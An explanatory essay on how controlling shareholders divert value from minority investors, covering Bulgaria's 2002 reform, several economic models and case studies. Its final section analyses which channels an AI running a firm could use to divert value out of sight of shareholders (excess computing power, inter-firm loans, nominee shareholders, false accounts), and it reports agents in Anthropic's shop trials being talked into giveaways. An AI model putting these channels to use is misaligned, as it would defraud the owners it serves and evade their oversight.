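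Atanasov and colleagues give a general formula for the fraction that the minority loses:

loss = discount on the new shares × (new shares / all shares after the issue) × (1 − k)

Here k is the number of new shares the minority buys, divided by the number proportional to their stake. At Sofarma k was about two-thirds, so minority shareholders as a group lost roughly a quarter of the value of their holdings.

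Minority shareholders could reasonably decline to buy shares worth 2.89 leva for 1 lev, because a controller who dilutes them may later force them out altogether. If they see an 80 percent chance that he will buy them out at 0.50, a new share is worth only about 0.98 to them, less than its price. A right to buy new shares therefore protects minority shareholders only if the law also protects them in a buyout.

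Bulgarian law gave minority shareholders little protection when a firm delisted. If nobody had traded a firm's shares for three months, its controller could delist it without offering the other shareholders anything. This was easy to arrange because the median firm's shares traded three times a year. Of the 492 firms, 386 left the exchange this way. Their minority shareholders kept their shares, but the companies no longer had to send them accounts.

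The other firms had to offer at least the average price of the previous three months, weighted by the number of shares traded, so one large trade could determine the minimum. Ropotamo's shares sold for between 13.66 and 20.70 lev in this period, except for one block that sold for 1.12. The block made up 97 percent of the trading and pulled the average down to about 1.66. Atanasov and colleagues list seven such cases, in which block trades cut the minimum price by an average of 72 percent. They suspect that the buyers and sellers of the blocks were related parties.

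### What the law changed

The former king's party won the 2001 election, and his government proposed the reforms that December. They took effect in June 2002, but the securities regulator enforced them from the start of the year.

| | Before 2002 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | Shareholders could buy in proportion but could not sell that right | Every shareholder received warrants, which traded on the exchange and lasted at least a month |
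| Leaving the exchange | Allowed without an offer if no shares had traded for three months | Allowed only when one owner had 90 percent |
| Offers to the other shareholders | Required on leaving the exchange if shares had traded | Required when an owner reached 50, 67 and 90 percent |
| Minimum price | Three-month average | The higher of that average, without block trades, and a fair value based on expected cash flows and similar firms |

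A majority of the minority shareholders also had to approve the buyout price, and so did the regulator.

A warrant is a right to buy a share at a set price. Shareholders who have no money to invest can protect themselves by selling it. At Sofarma, the right to pay 1 lev for a share worth 2.89 leva was worth 1.89 leva. Each old share would have carried 5.36 of these rights, worth 10.11 leva in total, which is exactly how much value the old share lost.

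In the same year, Bulgaria also cut the tax on company profits from as much as 40 percent to 22.5 percent, abolished the tax on gains from listed shares, and replaced the regulator with a more powerful one. A simple comparison of share prices before and after the law would mix the law's effect with the effects of these other changes.

### Share issues and buyouts after the law

Listed firms made 128 large share issues before the law, and 109 of these more than doubled the number of shares. On average, minority shareholders bought none of the new shares. In the 25 large issues of 2002 and 2003, they bought roughly in proportion to their existing stakes. The law did not cover firms that had already left the exchange, and minority shareholders in those firms remained shut out of new share issues.

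Atanasov and colleagues inferred these figures from ownership at the end of each year, so a controller's ordinary market purchases could look like exclusion of minority shareholders from the issue. They repeated the calculation assuming that the controller had bought every share traded that year. This raised the estimate of minority participation before the law to about 40 percent, but the change after the law was nearly as large as first estimated.

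Buyout offers also improved.

| | 10 offers before the law | 21 offers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Average premium over the market price | 12% | 74% |
| Median premium | 0.1% | 42% |
| Offers the controller later raised | 0 | 10 |
| Average price, relative to yearly sales | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Median price, relative to yearly sales | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The price relative to sales roughly quadrupled. That ratio is a better measure than the premium because dilution and manipulated trades had lowered many market prices before 2002. Thirty-one offers are a small sample, and records of the earlier ones cover only 2001. But the table omits firms that left the exchange without making an offer, so it probably understates the improvement.

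### Higher share prices and lower profits

To separate the law's effect from that of the tax cuts, Atanasov and colleagues compared firms that had more to gain from the new rules with firms that had less. They used data on which firms had left the exchange or diluted their shareholders between 1999 and 2001 to estimate how likely each remaining firm was to do either, based on its size, debt, profitability and ownership. Small, profitable firms were more likely to leave the exchange, and indebted firms were more likely to dilute. The low-risk group consisted of firms whose estimated likelihoods of leaving and diluting were both below the median.

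After the law, Tobin's q rose by 0.25 more at high-risk firms than at low-risk ones, compared with an average of 0.51 before it. Share prices rose by a larger percentage than q, because the study's measure of q includes the firm's debts at book value. For example, a firm with assets of 100, debts of 30 and shares worth 21 has a q of 0.51. If its q rises by 0.25, its shares are worth 46, more than twice as much. Bernard Black, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes* (2012) that share prices at high-risk firms had "roughly tripled". The research article gives no such estimate.

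The timing suggests that the law caused the gap between the two groups. The gap opened in the first quarter of 2002, when the regulator began to enforce the rules and the average q of high-risk firms jumped by 80 percent relative to the others.

The estimate is less certain than its size suggests. It rests on 126 firms, many of whose shares rarely traded. Their controllers had not yet taken them off the exchange, and may have been more honest than those who had delisted their firms. Atanasov and colleagues also compared firms that had a private owner with at least 20 percent to firms that did not, and found that q rose by 0.77 at the first group relative to the second. But the same equation implies that q fell by 0.71 at the second group, which probably contained few firms, so nearly all of the gap may have come from that fall. The main comparison is less affected by this problem, since it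 implies a fall of 0.17 at the low-risk firms.

Profits, however, fell by more at firms with a higher risk of leaving the exchange or diluting shareholders. If that risk was one standard deviation higher, return on assets fell by about 5 percentage points relative to other firms. The average return before the law was only 4 percent. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that controllers who could no longer take shares cheaply took more of the firm's earnings instead, for example through contracts with their own companies, which the law did not restrict.

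The debt-free firm used earlier to compare accounting ratios shows how switching could reduce the minority's gain without cancelling it.

| | Return on assets | Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|
| Before: investors see an even chance of losing 80% of their holdings to a cheap share issue and buyout | 10% | 0.60 |
| After: the controller takes nothing | 10% | 1.00 |
| After: he diverts a quarter of earnings every year | 7.5% | 0.75 |

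The minority keeps 0.15 of a possible gain of 0.40.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The risk of leaving the exchange and the risk of dilution depend on different traits, and firms with more of one risk tend to have less of the other, yet both risks predicted lower profits. A single trait such as size therefore can't easily explain the result.

But the 5 points measure a gap between high-risk and low-risk firms, which could have widened because low-risk firms did better. By the same equation, a firm with a 40 percent risk of leaving the exchange and a 20 percent risk of dilution would have raised its return by about 6 points. The tax cut is one possible reason, because it gave firms less incentive to hide profits, and those that had been hiding the most would have reported the largest increases.

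Share prices also give little sign of a switch to lasting diversion. If investors want a 10 percent return, a permanent fall of 5 percentage points in the return on assets should lower q by up to 0.5. Adding return on assets to the equation for q barely changed the estimates, so investors do not seem to have treated the lower profits as permanent. Substitution remains plausible, but confirming it would require data on the firms' dealings with their controllers.

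### A discounted share issue in the United States

The dilution formula also applies to Biglari Holdings, the American restaurant company whose operating margin fell under its chief executive, Sardar Biglari. In 2013 it announced that it would sell shareholders one new share for every five they held, at 38 percent below the market price. Suppose the market price was 100.

| | Buys the new share | Does not |
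|---|---|---|
| Five shares before the issue | 500 | 500 |
| Paid for the new share | 62 | 0 |
| Value afterward, at 93.67 a share | 562 | 468.33 |
| Gain or loss | 0 | –31.67 |

A shareholder who buys none of the new shares loses 6.3 percent if others buy all of them. The formula gives the same result, since 0.38 × 1/6 is about 0.063.

Atanasov and colleagues argue that the loss was larger because the market price already allowed for future tunneling. If the shares would have been worth 130 without that expectation, the loss is 8.7 percent of that value. They also note that Biglari had earlier merged every 20 shares into one. Someone with 80 old shares would have had four left, fewer than the five needed to get one new share. The share issue could also have increased his bonus, which depended on growth in the company's total book value, not book value per share.

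The claim that the issue would have harmed other shareholders even if everyone had taken part goes too far. Under the paper's own formula, the loss is zero at any price if everyone takes part. Black was an expert witness in the lawsuit over this share issue, so the account is best read as one side's case. The 6.3 percent figure is simple arithmetic and does not depend on his opinion.

### Transfers and waste

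The 31.67 that a Biglari shareholder loses goes to the people who buy the new shares. Similarly, most of what Bulgarian minority shareholders gained after 2002 was value that controlling shareholders would otherwise have taken. Higher share prices are therefore weak evidence that a country is richer. Diversion makes a country poorer when the opportunity to divert, or the fear of diversion, changes what firms build.

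Suppose a firm needs 100 from outside investors for a project that will be worth 130. If investors expect the controller to divert 30 percent of that value, they expect to get at most 91, even if he offers them every share. They will refuse, and the project won't be built. The economy loses 30 although the controller has taken nothing. Bulgaria looked like this before 2002. Atanasov and colleagues knew of no share issue from that period that a Bulgarian firm had made to raise money for the business. Such issues began to appear after the law, but there were too few in the first two years to have added much to investment.

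Diversion can also lead to too much investment. *Agency Conflicts, Investment, and Asset Pricing* (Albuquerque and Wang, 2007) models an economy in which controllers can divert part of their firms' output, at a cost that rises with the share they take. A bigger firm has more output to divert, so a controller reinvests profits that he should pay out as dividends. The extra investment also makes output less stable, and investors demand a higher return for the added risk, which lowers share prices further.

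Researchers set a model to match estimates of private benefits in the United States and South Korea, then asked what would happen if investor protection became perfect.

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the stock market | 2.5% | 22% |
| What outside shareholders would give up for the change, as a share of their capital | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| What controllers would give up to prevent it, as a share of theirs | 2.1% | 8.4% |

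The last two rows give a rough way to separate transfer from waste. If controllers owned 40 percent of Korea's capital, outsiders would gain 6.7 percent of the total and controllers would lose 3.4 percent. About half of the outsiders' gain would then be a transfer from controllers, and the rest would come from waste that better protection would end. If controllers owned 57 percent, their loss would cancel the outsiders' gain. The 22 percent rise in the stock market is therefore a poor measure of the country's overall gain.

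These figures come from a model that assumes all firms are identical and have no debt, and any errors in the estimates of private benefits affect them too. In a sample of 40 countries, Albuquerque and Wang found that economic growth and share returns were more volatile in those that invested more relative to their capital, as the model predicts. This supports the link between investment and risk, but it does not show that diversion caused the investment.

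Industry data show more directly where investment goes. Wurgler (2000), in *Financial markets and the allocation of capital*, studied up to 28 manufacturing industries in each of 65 countries between 1963 and 1995. For each country, he estimated how much investment in an industry grew when the industry's value added (its sales minus the cost of materials and services) grew by 1 percent. A high figure means money moves toward growing industries and away from shrinking ones.

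| | Growth in investment for each 1% growth in value added |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.99% |
| United Kingdom | 0.81% |
| United States | 0.72% |
| Average of 65 countries | 0.43% |
| Mexico | 0.34% |
| India | 0.10% |

When an industry's value added grew by 10 percent, investment in it rose by about 7 percent in the United States and 1 percent in India. Countries with larger stock and credit markets did not invest more overall, but they allocated investment better across industries.

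Wurgler then scored 41 countries from 0 to 10 on the legal rights of shareholders and lenders, adjusted for how well each country enforced its laws. On average, the figure was 0.06 higher for each extra point. Britain scored 7.7 and Mexico 0.5, which predicts a gap of 0.44 between their figures, close to the actual gap of 0.47. But the score explains only a fifth of the variation among the 41 countries, and the link disappears in a smaller sample of 22 countries once he allows for state ownership and for how much share prices reveal about individual firms.

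A narrower result held up better in the smaller sample. Where investors had stronger rights, declining industries cut investment more sharply relative to how much growing industries raised it. This fits the model of controllers who keep money in the firm better than it fits the example of the project nobody funds. Wurgler suggests that shareholders with enforceable rights can press managers to pay out cash instead of spending it on a shrinking business.

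The evidence does not establish that weak rights cause the bad investment. Wurgler used the origin of each country's legal system to isolate the effect of financial markets, but legal systems may affect investment in other ways. The estimates by Dyck and Zingales have the same problem. Wurgler also did not measure diversion, so a country's low figure may reflect state planning, trade barriers or poor data.

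Weak protection may also persist because controlling shareholders defend it. Albuquerque and Wang point out that they are often among the strongest lobbies in the countries that protect investors least. Morck and colleagues argue that where a few families control much of the economy, their political influence can preserve weak institutions and slow growth, a result they call economic entrenchment. Bulgaria changed its law only after the controllers of nearly 500 firms had taken them off the exchange, so those controllers had less reason to resist.

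## What the cases share: the cost of diversion sets its amount

The table compares twelve cases. In some of them, including Coca-Cola Enterprises, the diversion is an inference that no court has confirmed.

| Case | Channel | Controller's stake | Who lost | Hidden? | What ended it | Recovery or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcilli | Exports sold cheaply to the parent | 51% | Minority owners | No | No court action | None awarded |
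| Peronnet | Warehouse built by the family's own company | Controlling | Minority shareholder | No | No court action | None awarded |
| Coca-Cola Enterprises | Overpriced bottling plants | 49% | Other shareholders | No, but prices hard to judge | No court action | None; suit came too late |
| Yukos | Cheap oil, then cheap new shares | 90% of Yukos | Subsidiaries' outside shareholders | Partly | Controller's change of course | Share swap on poor terms |
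| Gazprom | Cheap gas and gas fields | Managers; the state was the largest owner | State and private shareholders | Partly | New chief executive | Assets reportedly worth billions of dollars |
| Bulgarian firms | Cheap new shares, delistings | Usually over 20% | Minority shareholders | No | 2002 law | Better prices in later buyouts |
| Mexican banks | Loans to owners' firms | 42% for all insiders at Serfin | Deposit insurer | Partly | Failures and rescues | 27% of bad related loans |
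| PrivatBank | Loans to owners' firms | Controlling | Taxpayers | Yes | State takeover | $1.76 billion plus interest awarded |
| American thrifts | Payouts from paper profits | Up to 100% | Deposit insurer, taxpayers | Partly | Closure | $38 million of $846 million ordered |
| Parmalat | Payments to family businesses | 51% | Lenders, shareholders | Yes | Lack of cash | Prison sentence for the founder |
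| Satyam | Sale and pledge of overpriced shares | 8.6% in 2008 | Lenders, share buyers | Yes | Founder's confession | 6.24 billion rupees plus interest ordered |
| Mediaset | Overpriced film rights | Controlling | Tax authority, other shareholders | Yes | Unclear | Damages to the tax agency |

No lawsuit by minority shareholders ended the diversion in any of these twelve cases, although a Belgian court barred further transfers from Barro. Governments and regulators stopped the diversion in several cases, and in others it ended when the money ran out. Gazprom recovered the most, probably because its largest shareholder was the state. These well-known cases probably make the usual outcome look worse than it is, because a deal that independent directors block in advance rarely becomes famous.

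The legal treatment of each channel explains more than the size of the controller's stake, which explains little by itself because it ranged from 8.6 to 100 percent. Sarcem and the Peronnet family dealt openly with their companies, and the courts allowed it. Where the law was more likely to punish diversion, controllers paid for concealment, such as the chain of intermediaries that sold film rights to Mediaset and the forged bank letter at Parmalat. They also risked prison. These expenses and risks make up the cost of diversion.

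### A model of how much a controller takes

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, model a controller who weighs this cost against what he gains. He owns a fraction a of the firm's cash-flow rights. He diverts a fraction s of its profit and pays out the rest as dividends. The cost of diversion falls on him and rises faster as he takes more. It also depends on k, which measures how hard the law makes diversion. In the simplest version the cost is ½ks², so out of a profit of 1 he receives

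a(1 − s) + s − ½ks²

If he diverts slightly more, he gains the extra amount but loses a fraction a of it in dividends on his own shares, so each extra unit brings him 1 − a. It also costs him ks. He stops when the two are equal:

s = (1 − a) / k, up to a maximum of 1

The table applies the formula to a controller with 30 percent of the shares.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profit he diverts | 100% | 35% | 7% |
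| He keeps, after costs | 75% | 42.25% | 32.45% |
| Minority shareholders get | 0 | 45.5% | 65.1% |
| Wasted | 25% | 12.25% | 2.45% |

If he took nothing, he would get 30 percent and the minority 70. At k = 2, he gains 12.25 percentage points and the minority loses 24.5. Half of the minority's loss is his gain, and the other half is a deadweight cost. This even split follows from assuming that the cost rises with the square of s, and other assumptions would give a different split.

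A better law can increase waste. At k = 0.1, the controlling shareholder diverts the whole profit and wastes 5 percent of it in the process. At k = 0.5, he still diverts everything but wastes five times as much, and the minority still gets nothing. The minority benefits only when k rises above 0.7, because he then leaves some of the profit undiverted.

A larger stake also reduces diversion, but by less where the law is strong. Raising the stake by ten percentage points lowers s by 5 points at k = 2 and by 1 point at k = 10. A pyramid increases diversion because it lowers the controlling shareholder's stake, a, without loosening his control.

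Nobody observes k directly, but the block premiums that Dyck and Zingales measured give a rough idea of its size. Suppose each premium equals the controller's net gain from diversion and he owns 30 percent of the shares.

| | Private benefits, % of the market value of equity | Implied diversion | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 65 | 50% of profit | 1.4 |
| Average of 39 countries | 14 | 18% | 4 |
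| United States | 1 | 1.5% | 46 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the premium contains only diverted profit. Prestige and the buyer's plans for the firm can also raise the premium, and if they do, the true k is higher.

### Do share prices fit the model?

Investors pay only for the profit they expect to receive, so the model predicts a higher Tobin's q where the law is stronger and where the controller owns more. La Porta and colleagues tested this on 539 firms in 27 rich economies, using data mostly from 1995 and 1996. From each country they took the 20 largest nonfinancial firms with a shareholder who held more than 10 percent of the votes. They measured legal protection by whether a country's company law came from English common law, and separately by their 0-to-6 index of minority rights. They controlled for each firm's past sales growth because investors pay more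 for firms with good opportunities.

| Change | Estimated rise in Tobin's q |
|---|---|
| From civil law to common law | 0.28 |
| Two more points on the index of minority rights | about 0.2 |
| Controller's stake rises from 20% to 30%, civil law | 0.026 |
| Controller's stake rises from 20% to 30%, common law | 0.016 |

The typical firm in the sample had a q of about 1.3, so the effect of the law is substantial. La Porta and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of ownership is small. It was smaller in common-law countries, as the model predicts, but that difference could be due to chance. When they use the index, their text gives ownership effects of 0.05 in a country scoring 2 and 0.03 in one scoring 4, but their published coefficients imply only about 0.03 and 0.01.

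The small ownership effect is roughly what the model produces with plausible numbers. If firms earn about 1.4 for each unit invested, a rise of 0.026 in q implies that k is about 5 in civil-law countries, close to the 4 in the previous table. But given the estimate's margin of error, k could be anything above about 3.

The evidence that the law matters is also weaker than it looks from the headline figure. The regressions explain only about 8 percent of the variation in q. The typical firm had a q of 1.74 in the Netherlands and 1.67 in Greece, which both scored 2 on the index, but only 1.16 in Hong Kong, which scored 5. The common-law advantage was no longer statistically significant after La Porta and colleagues controlled for firm size, although the index remained significant when they also included ownership.

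They consider whether the gap arises because investors pay less for shares that are hard to sell, as shares often are in countries with small stock markets. They argue that this cannot be the reason, because firms that face a higher cost of capital should invest less until their last project is worth what it costs. This argument assumes that firms everywhere invest sensibly, which the evidence on investment in shrinking industries makes doubtful.

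Controllers in the sample held an average of 39 percent of the votes and 29 percent of the cash-flow rights, and those with more of one usually had more of the other. A controller with a bigger stake therefore has less reason to divert but may also have more power to do it, and the two effects partly cancel. Another study, which separated these effects in East Asia, found that share values rose with cash-flow rights and fell with control.

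### Raising money from people who expect diversion

The model takes the firm and the controller's stake as given. *Investor protection and equity markets* (Shleifer and Wolfenzon, 2002) starts earlier, with a founder deciding how many shares to sell and how large a firm to build. In this version, k is the probability that the authorities catch him diverting money. If caught, he returns the money and pays a fine.

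Suppose the founder has 100 of his own money and a project that returns 20 percent, while investors can earn 10 percent elsewhere. He sells 70 percent of the shares. If he diverts a fraction d of the firm's revenue, he is fined d² of that revenue with probability k. He increases d until the expected extra fine, k × 2d, equals his expected extra gain, (1 − k) × 0.7.

| | 50% chance of getting caught | 80% chance of getting caught |
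|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue he tries to divert | 35% | 8.75% |
| Outside shareholders expect, out of their 70% | 57.75% | 68.8% |
| They invest | 170 | 300 |
| Size of the firm | 270 | 400 |
| Founder's gain, after expected fines | 7 | 34 |

The founder bears the cost in both cases, because outside shareholders pay less when they expect more diversion. He would be better off if they believed a promise not to divert, but they don't, because he gains by breaking it once he has their money. A stricter law makes the promise credible. In the full model, he can respond to a weak law by selling fewer shares, which leaves him with a smaller firm and a larger stake in it.

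Shleifer and Wolfenzon predict that better investor protection gives a country larger firms, more of them, higher dividends and a bigger stock market. They also suggest that little capital flows from rich countries to poor ones, even though it is scarce there, because investors expect to receive too little of what it earns.

Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model matches eight patterns that earlier studies had found, including lower private benefits in countries with better shareholder protection. Shleifer co-wrote several of those studies. Because the two knew the patterns beforehand, the match is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction of something new would be.

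Their account of reform is more distinctive. When the law improves, all founders can raise more money, and in a closed economy their competition for savings pushes up interest rates. In an open economy, foreign savings limit that increase. Founders there should therefore gain more from reform, or lose less, and be more willing to lobby for it.

The model excludes fines so large that nobody would divert. Shleifer and Wolfenzon note that such fines are rare because courts sometimes convict innocent people, defendants have limited wealth, and powerful defendants facing ruin may corrupt the courts. Large fines may also yield little, as when the American government collected only $38 million from thrift fraud defendants.

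### Bad years and rescues

In the first model, the controller divides up profit that the firm has already made, so how well business is going doesn't affect his decision. If he instead takes money before the firm invests it, he compares keeping a unit now with his share of what it would earn. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunneling*, use a rule of this kind. In the notation above, where R is what each unit left in the firm earns back, it becomes

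s = (1 − aR) / k

With a 30 percent stake and k = 2, the controlling shareholder takes 27.5 percent of the money when R is 1.5 and 35 percent when R falls to 1. The return on the remaining money, per unit the firm started with, drops 40 percent, from 1.09 to 0.65. If the law were stronger and k were 10, it would drop 34 percent, close to the 33 percent drop in R. A bad year therefore hurts shareholders more where the law is weak.

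Diversion could help explain the financial crisis that spread from Asia through emerging markets in 1997 and 1998. In *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis*, Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999) found that measures of corporate governance, especially the protection of minority shareholders, explained the falls in currencies and share prices better than standard economic indicators did. Countries with weak protection may have been fragile in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that diversion deepened the crisis.

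Some controllers did the opposite and put money into their firms. In 1999 Lee Kun Hee, whose family controlled the Samsung group, gave part of his personal wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was close to bankruptcy. Indonesia's Salim group sold private assets in the Netherlands to rescue its listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines.

Friedman and colleagues explain such propping by adding debt to the model. If the firm cannot pay its lenders, it closes, and the controller loses its future dividends and everything he could have diverted later. Suppose a firm has 100 to invest and owes 50 at the end of the year. Its controller owns 30 percent, k is 2, and keeping the firm open is worth 40 to him.

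| Each 100 invested earns back | He takes, if the firm has no debt | He takes, if it owes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 32 | 32 |
| 70 | 39.5 | 28.6 |
| 45 | 43 | –11 (he puts money in) |
| 40 | 44 | 50, and the firm fails |

In a moderately bad year, debt makes him take less, and it may lead him to put his own money into the firm. At 45, the firm would earn too little to repay its lenders even if he took nothing, so he adds 11 to keep it open. At 40, he would have to add 25, which is no longer worth it to him, so he takes as much as he can and lets the firm fail. A small change in the firm's prospects can therefore switch him from supporting the firm to looting it. Friedman and Johnson, in *Propping and Looting when Investor Protection is Weak*, conclude that shareholders' returns in such countries can cluster around two very different outcomes.

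The model may also explain why investors lend in countries where the courts won't help them seize collateral, because a controller who wants to keep the firm has a reason to repay.

Rescues are hard to study because the people who benefit don't complain. Friedman and colleagues assumed that a controller who can easily move money out of a firm, for example through a pyramid, can also easily move it in. They compared share prices in five Asian countries between July 1997 and August 1998. An extra 10 percentage points of debt went with an extra fall in share price of 4.6 percentage points in firms outside pyramids, but only 2.4 in pyramid firms.

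This is consistent with investors expecting controllers to rescue indebted pyramid firms. But among firms without debt, share prices fell more for those in pyramids, and groups may also have had easier access to bank loans. The study has no direct evidence of money moving into the firms.

Even a real rescue may harm other shareholders. The Salim group also used money from a listed Hong Kong company to support a listed Indonesian one, and some of the Hong Kong company's minority shareholders complained that they were paying for it.

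### Which cases fit

The basic model explains Bulgaria fairly well. The 2002 law made cheap share issues and buyouts much harder, controllers largely stopped making them, and share prices rose. The model also explains why diversion at Yukos became more aggressive after Menatep's default in 1998. If Khodorkovsky's stake in Yukos fell from 90 percent to about 60, his net gain from each dollar diverted from the company rose from 10 cents to about 40.

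The version with bad years fits the Mexican banks and Parmalat, where the money going to the owners' other businesses surged shortly before the collapse.

The model cannot explain why Khodorkovsky later stopped taking value from other shareholders while he still had a stake of roughly 60 percent. Because it covers only one year, it leaves out the reason a controller has to protect the share price when he plans to sell shares or use them to buy companies.

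A sole owner has a = 1, so the formula predicts that he diverts nothing. Yet some sole owners of American thrifts looted them into bankruptcy. They gained by paying themselves more than their thrifts were worth and leaving the insurer with the debt. The model omits this because it has no creditors. The version with debt predicts looting only when returns are low, but thrift owners could also loot in good years by making loans that produced false profits.

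**Forged accounts.** The model assumes that investors know how much to expect the controller to take, but forged accounts hid this from investors in Parmalat and Satyam. A forger also cannot choose the amount afresh each year, because the cost of earlier forgery continues. Once Parmalat had reported cash that did not exist, its managers had to keep forging documents and borrowing to cover the gap, and the risk of prison grew even in years when the family took nothing.

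A controller who diverts an opportunity by starting his own business outside the firm does not take a fraction of the firm's profit, and rules on contracts between the two companies do not raise his cost of diversion. A country can therefore have a high k for unfair contracts and a k near zero for diverted opportunities.

**Switching channels.** Atanasov and colleagues criticize existing models, including the two described above, for using a single number for every kind of tunneling. Extending such a model to two channels shows why this matters. Suppose a controller with 30 percent of the shares can take profit through cheap share issues or through contracts with his own company, each with a k of 2. If the two costs were separate, a stricter rule on share issues would not change what he took through contracts. But the total amount missing may attract attention, so taking more through one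 channel makes the other riskier. Suppose this adds a cost equal to the product of the fractions taken through each channel.

| | Before | After k for share issues rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Taken through share issues | 23% | 4% |
| Taken through contracts | 23% | 33% |
| Total | 47% | 37% |

The new rule still helps minority shareholders, but total diversion falls by only half as much as diversion through share issues, because controllers switch partly to other methods. Controllers in Bulgaria may have switched in this way after 2002, when profits fell by more at the firms most likely to have diluted their shareholders.

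## Which of these channels an AI in control of a firm could use

Every controller described so far was a person or a company that people ran. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a future in which people own companies but do no work, and AI systems run the companies. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why owners would then receive nearly all income. Today an extra machine is worth less when there are too few workers to operate it, so wages rise as capital accumulates. Owners of capital in rich countries have therefore received only 20 to 40 percent of national income. Machines that can do every job would remove this limit on the owners' share.

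People would then depend on dividends as most now depend on wages. Many would start with no shares, since 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. Small investors can also rarely buy into private firms, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

An AI that runs a firm but owns none of it resembles the salaried managers whom Berle and Means described. Shareholders can replace such a manager with a better one, but if they dismiss an AI, its replacement may be another copy of the same model.

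### Shops that AI agents run

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small office shop. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit. The agent, named Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic concluded in its own *Project Vend* that it would not hire Claudius.

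In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius performed better with newer models and tools and had few weeks with a loss. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to stop Claudius from giving goods away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better than adding a chief executive.

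Andon Labs then moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent named Luna, also based on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a San Francisco shop called Andon Market (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna chooses the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although it had lost track of the staff policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). In Stockholm, another agent runs a café with its own budget and full operating authority (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026).

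Andon Market lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September account of a shop that had no customers and was still losing money.

These reports describe bad judgment and excessive generosity, but none describes an agent enriching itself. Value left the firm and went to whoever asked for it. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one of the vending agents into giving away its entire stock. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

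People could also step in at any time. Claudius could not pay for anything without a person's approval. When it confused a vote on the chief executive agent's name with an election for the job, and announced that an employee had won, the organizers overruled it. The shops therefore offer little evidence about how an agent would act if it had large sums of money and inattentive owners.

### Who owns the shop

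In law, Andon Market belongs to Andon Labs, and Luna is an AI tool that the startup uses to run the shop. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and, according to bzh.life, is the staff's legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the startup also built in protections for the staff. The shop's website nevertheless calls it "AI-owned" and carries a message signed by Luna as "Owner".

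An AI can't sit on the board of an ordinary American company either. Delaware law, for example, requires every director to be a human being. But if the human directors approve everything an AI proposes, the AI controls the firm without holding any votes. A researcher who identified controllers by their shareholdings, as La Porta and colleagues did, would miss it.

Some scholars want to give AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law would worsen conflict between humans and advanced AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi proposes that AI systems with consistent goals should be able to earn wages and own shares, land and bonds, though he does not think this makes sense for current models. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

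### What each channel needs

Without such rights, an AI could use some kinds of tunneling more easily than others, mainly those in which nobody has to own what leaves the firm.

| Channel | Earlier case | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap new shares, forced buyouts | Yukos, Bulgaria | An owner to hold the shares |
| Business opportunities | Peronnet, Hyundai Glovis | Another firm to pursue them |
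| Loans that nobody repays | Mexican banks, PrivatBank | A friendly borrower |
| Unfair prices for goods or assets | Marcilli, Gazprom | A friendly buyer or supplier |
| Too much computing power | Excessive pay at Steak 'n Shake | Control only |
| Spending on the controller's own aims | A newspaper that loses money | Control only |
| False accounts | Parmalat, Satyam | Control, and auditors who miss it |

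An AI that cannot own shares could have a company hold them, with a human as that company's owner on paper. Yukos and PrivatBank both used supposedly independent companies in this way. But the human could keep the shares, and the AI would have no legal right to get them back, which makes this channel riskier for an AI than for a person.

**Business opportunities and loans.** An AI may not need to own the company it diverts value to if it already runs that company. Suppose it manages firm A, whose shareholders question its decisions, and firm B, whose shareholders never do. It can move a project from A to B, or have A lend to B without collateral, and then use the money more freely there. The allegations about Tesla and xAI involve staff, chips and data as well as a business idea, and an AI running both companies could move all of these.

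Shareholdings are far from equal, and a transfer from a listed company to a private one would usually move wealth from small investors to large ones. If each person owned the same fraction of every firm, a transfer from A to B would cost them nothing in itself, because B would gain what A lost. They would lose only if the AI wasted the money or spent it on something they didn't want.

**Computing power.** An AI manager could buy more computing power than its firm needs and use the excess for its own projects. The supplier would charge the market price and need not be complicit. Shareholders would see only a lower profit margin, which they could compare with that of similar firms. But if the same model ran all those firms, they might all overspend by the same amount, and the comparison would not reveal it. The comparison of Coca-Cola's bottler with Pepsi's had the same weakness.

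**The AI's own aims.** An AI could also have a firm pay for things that please it, as a chairman might keep an unprofitable newspaper. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of employees, offers a very small example. One agent offered $3 for a set of ping-pong balls that it wanted for itself. Its human had allowed it one gift under $5, so it diverted nothing, but it chose something the human had no evident use for, and it needed no property rights to do so.

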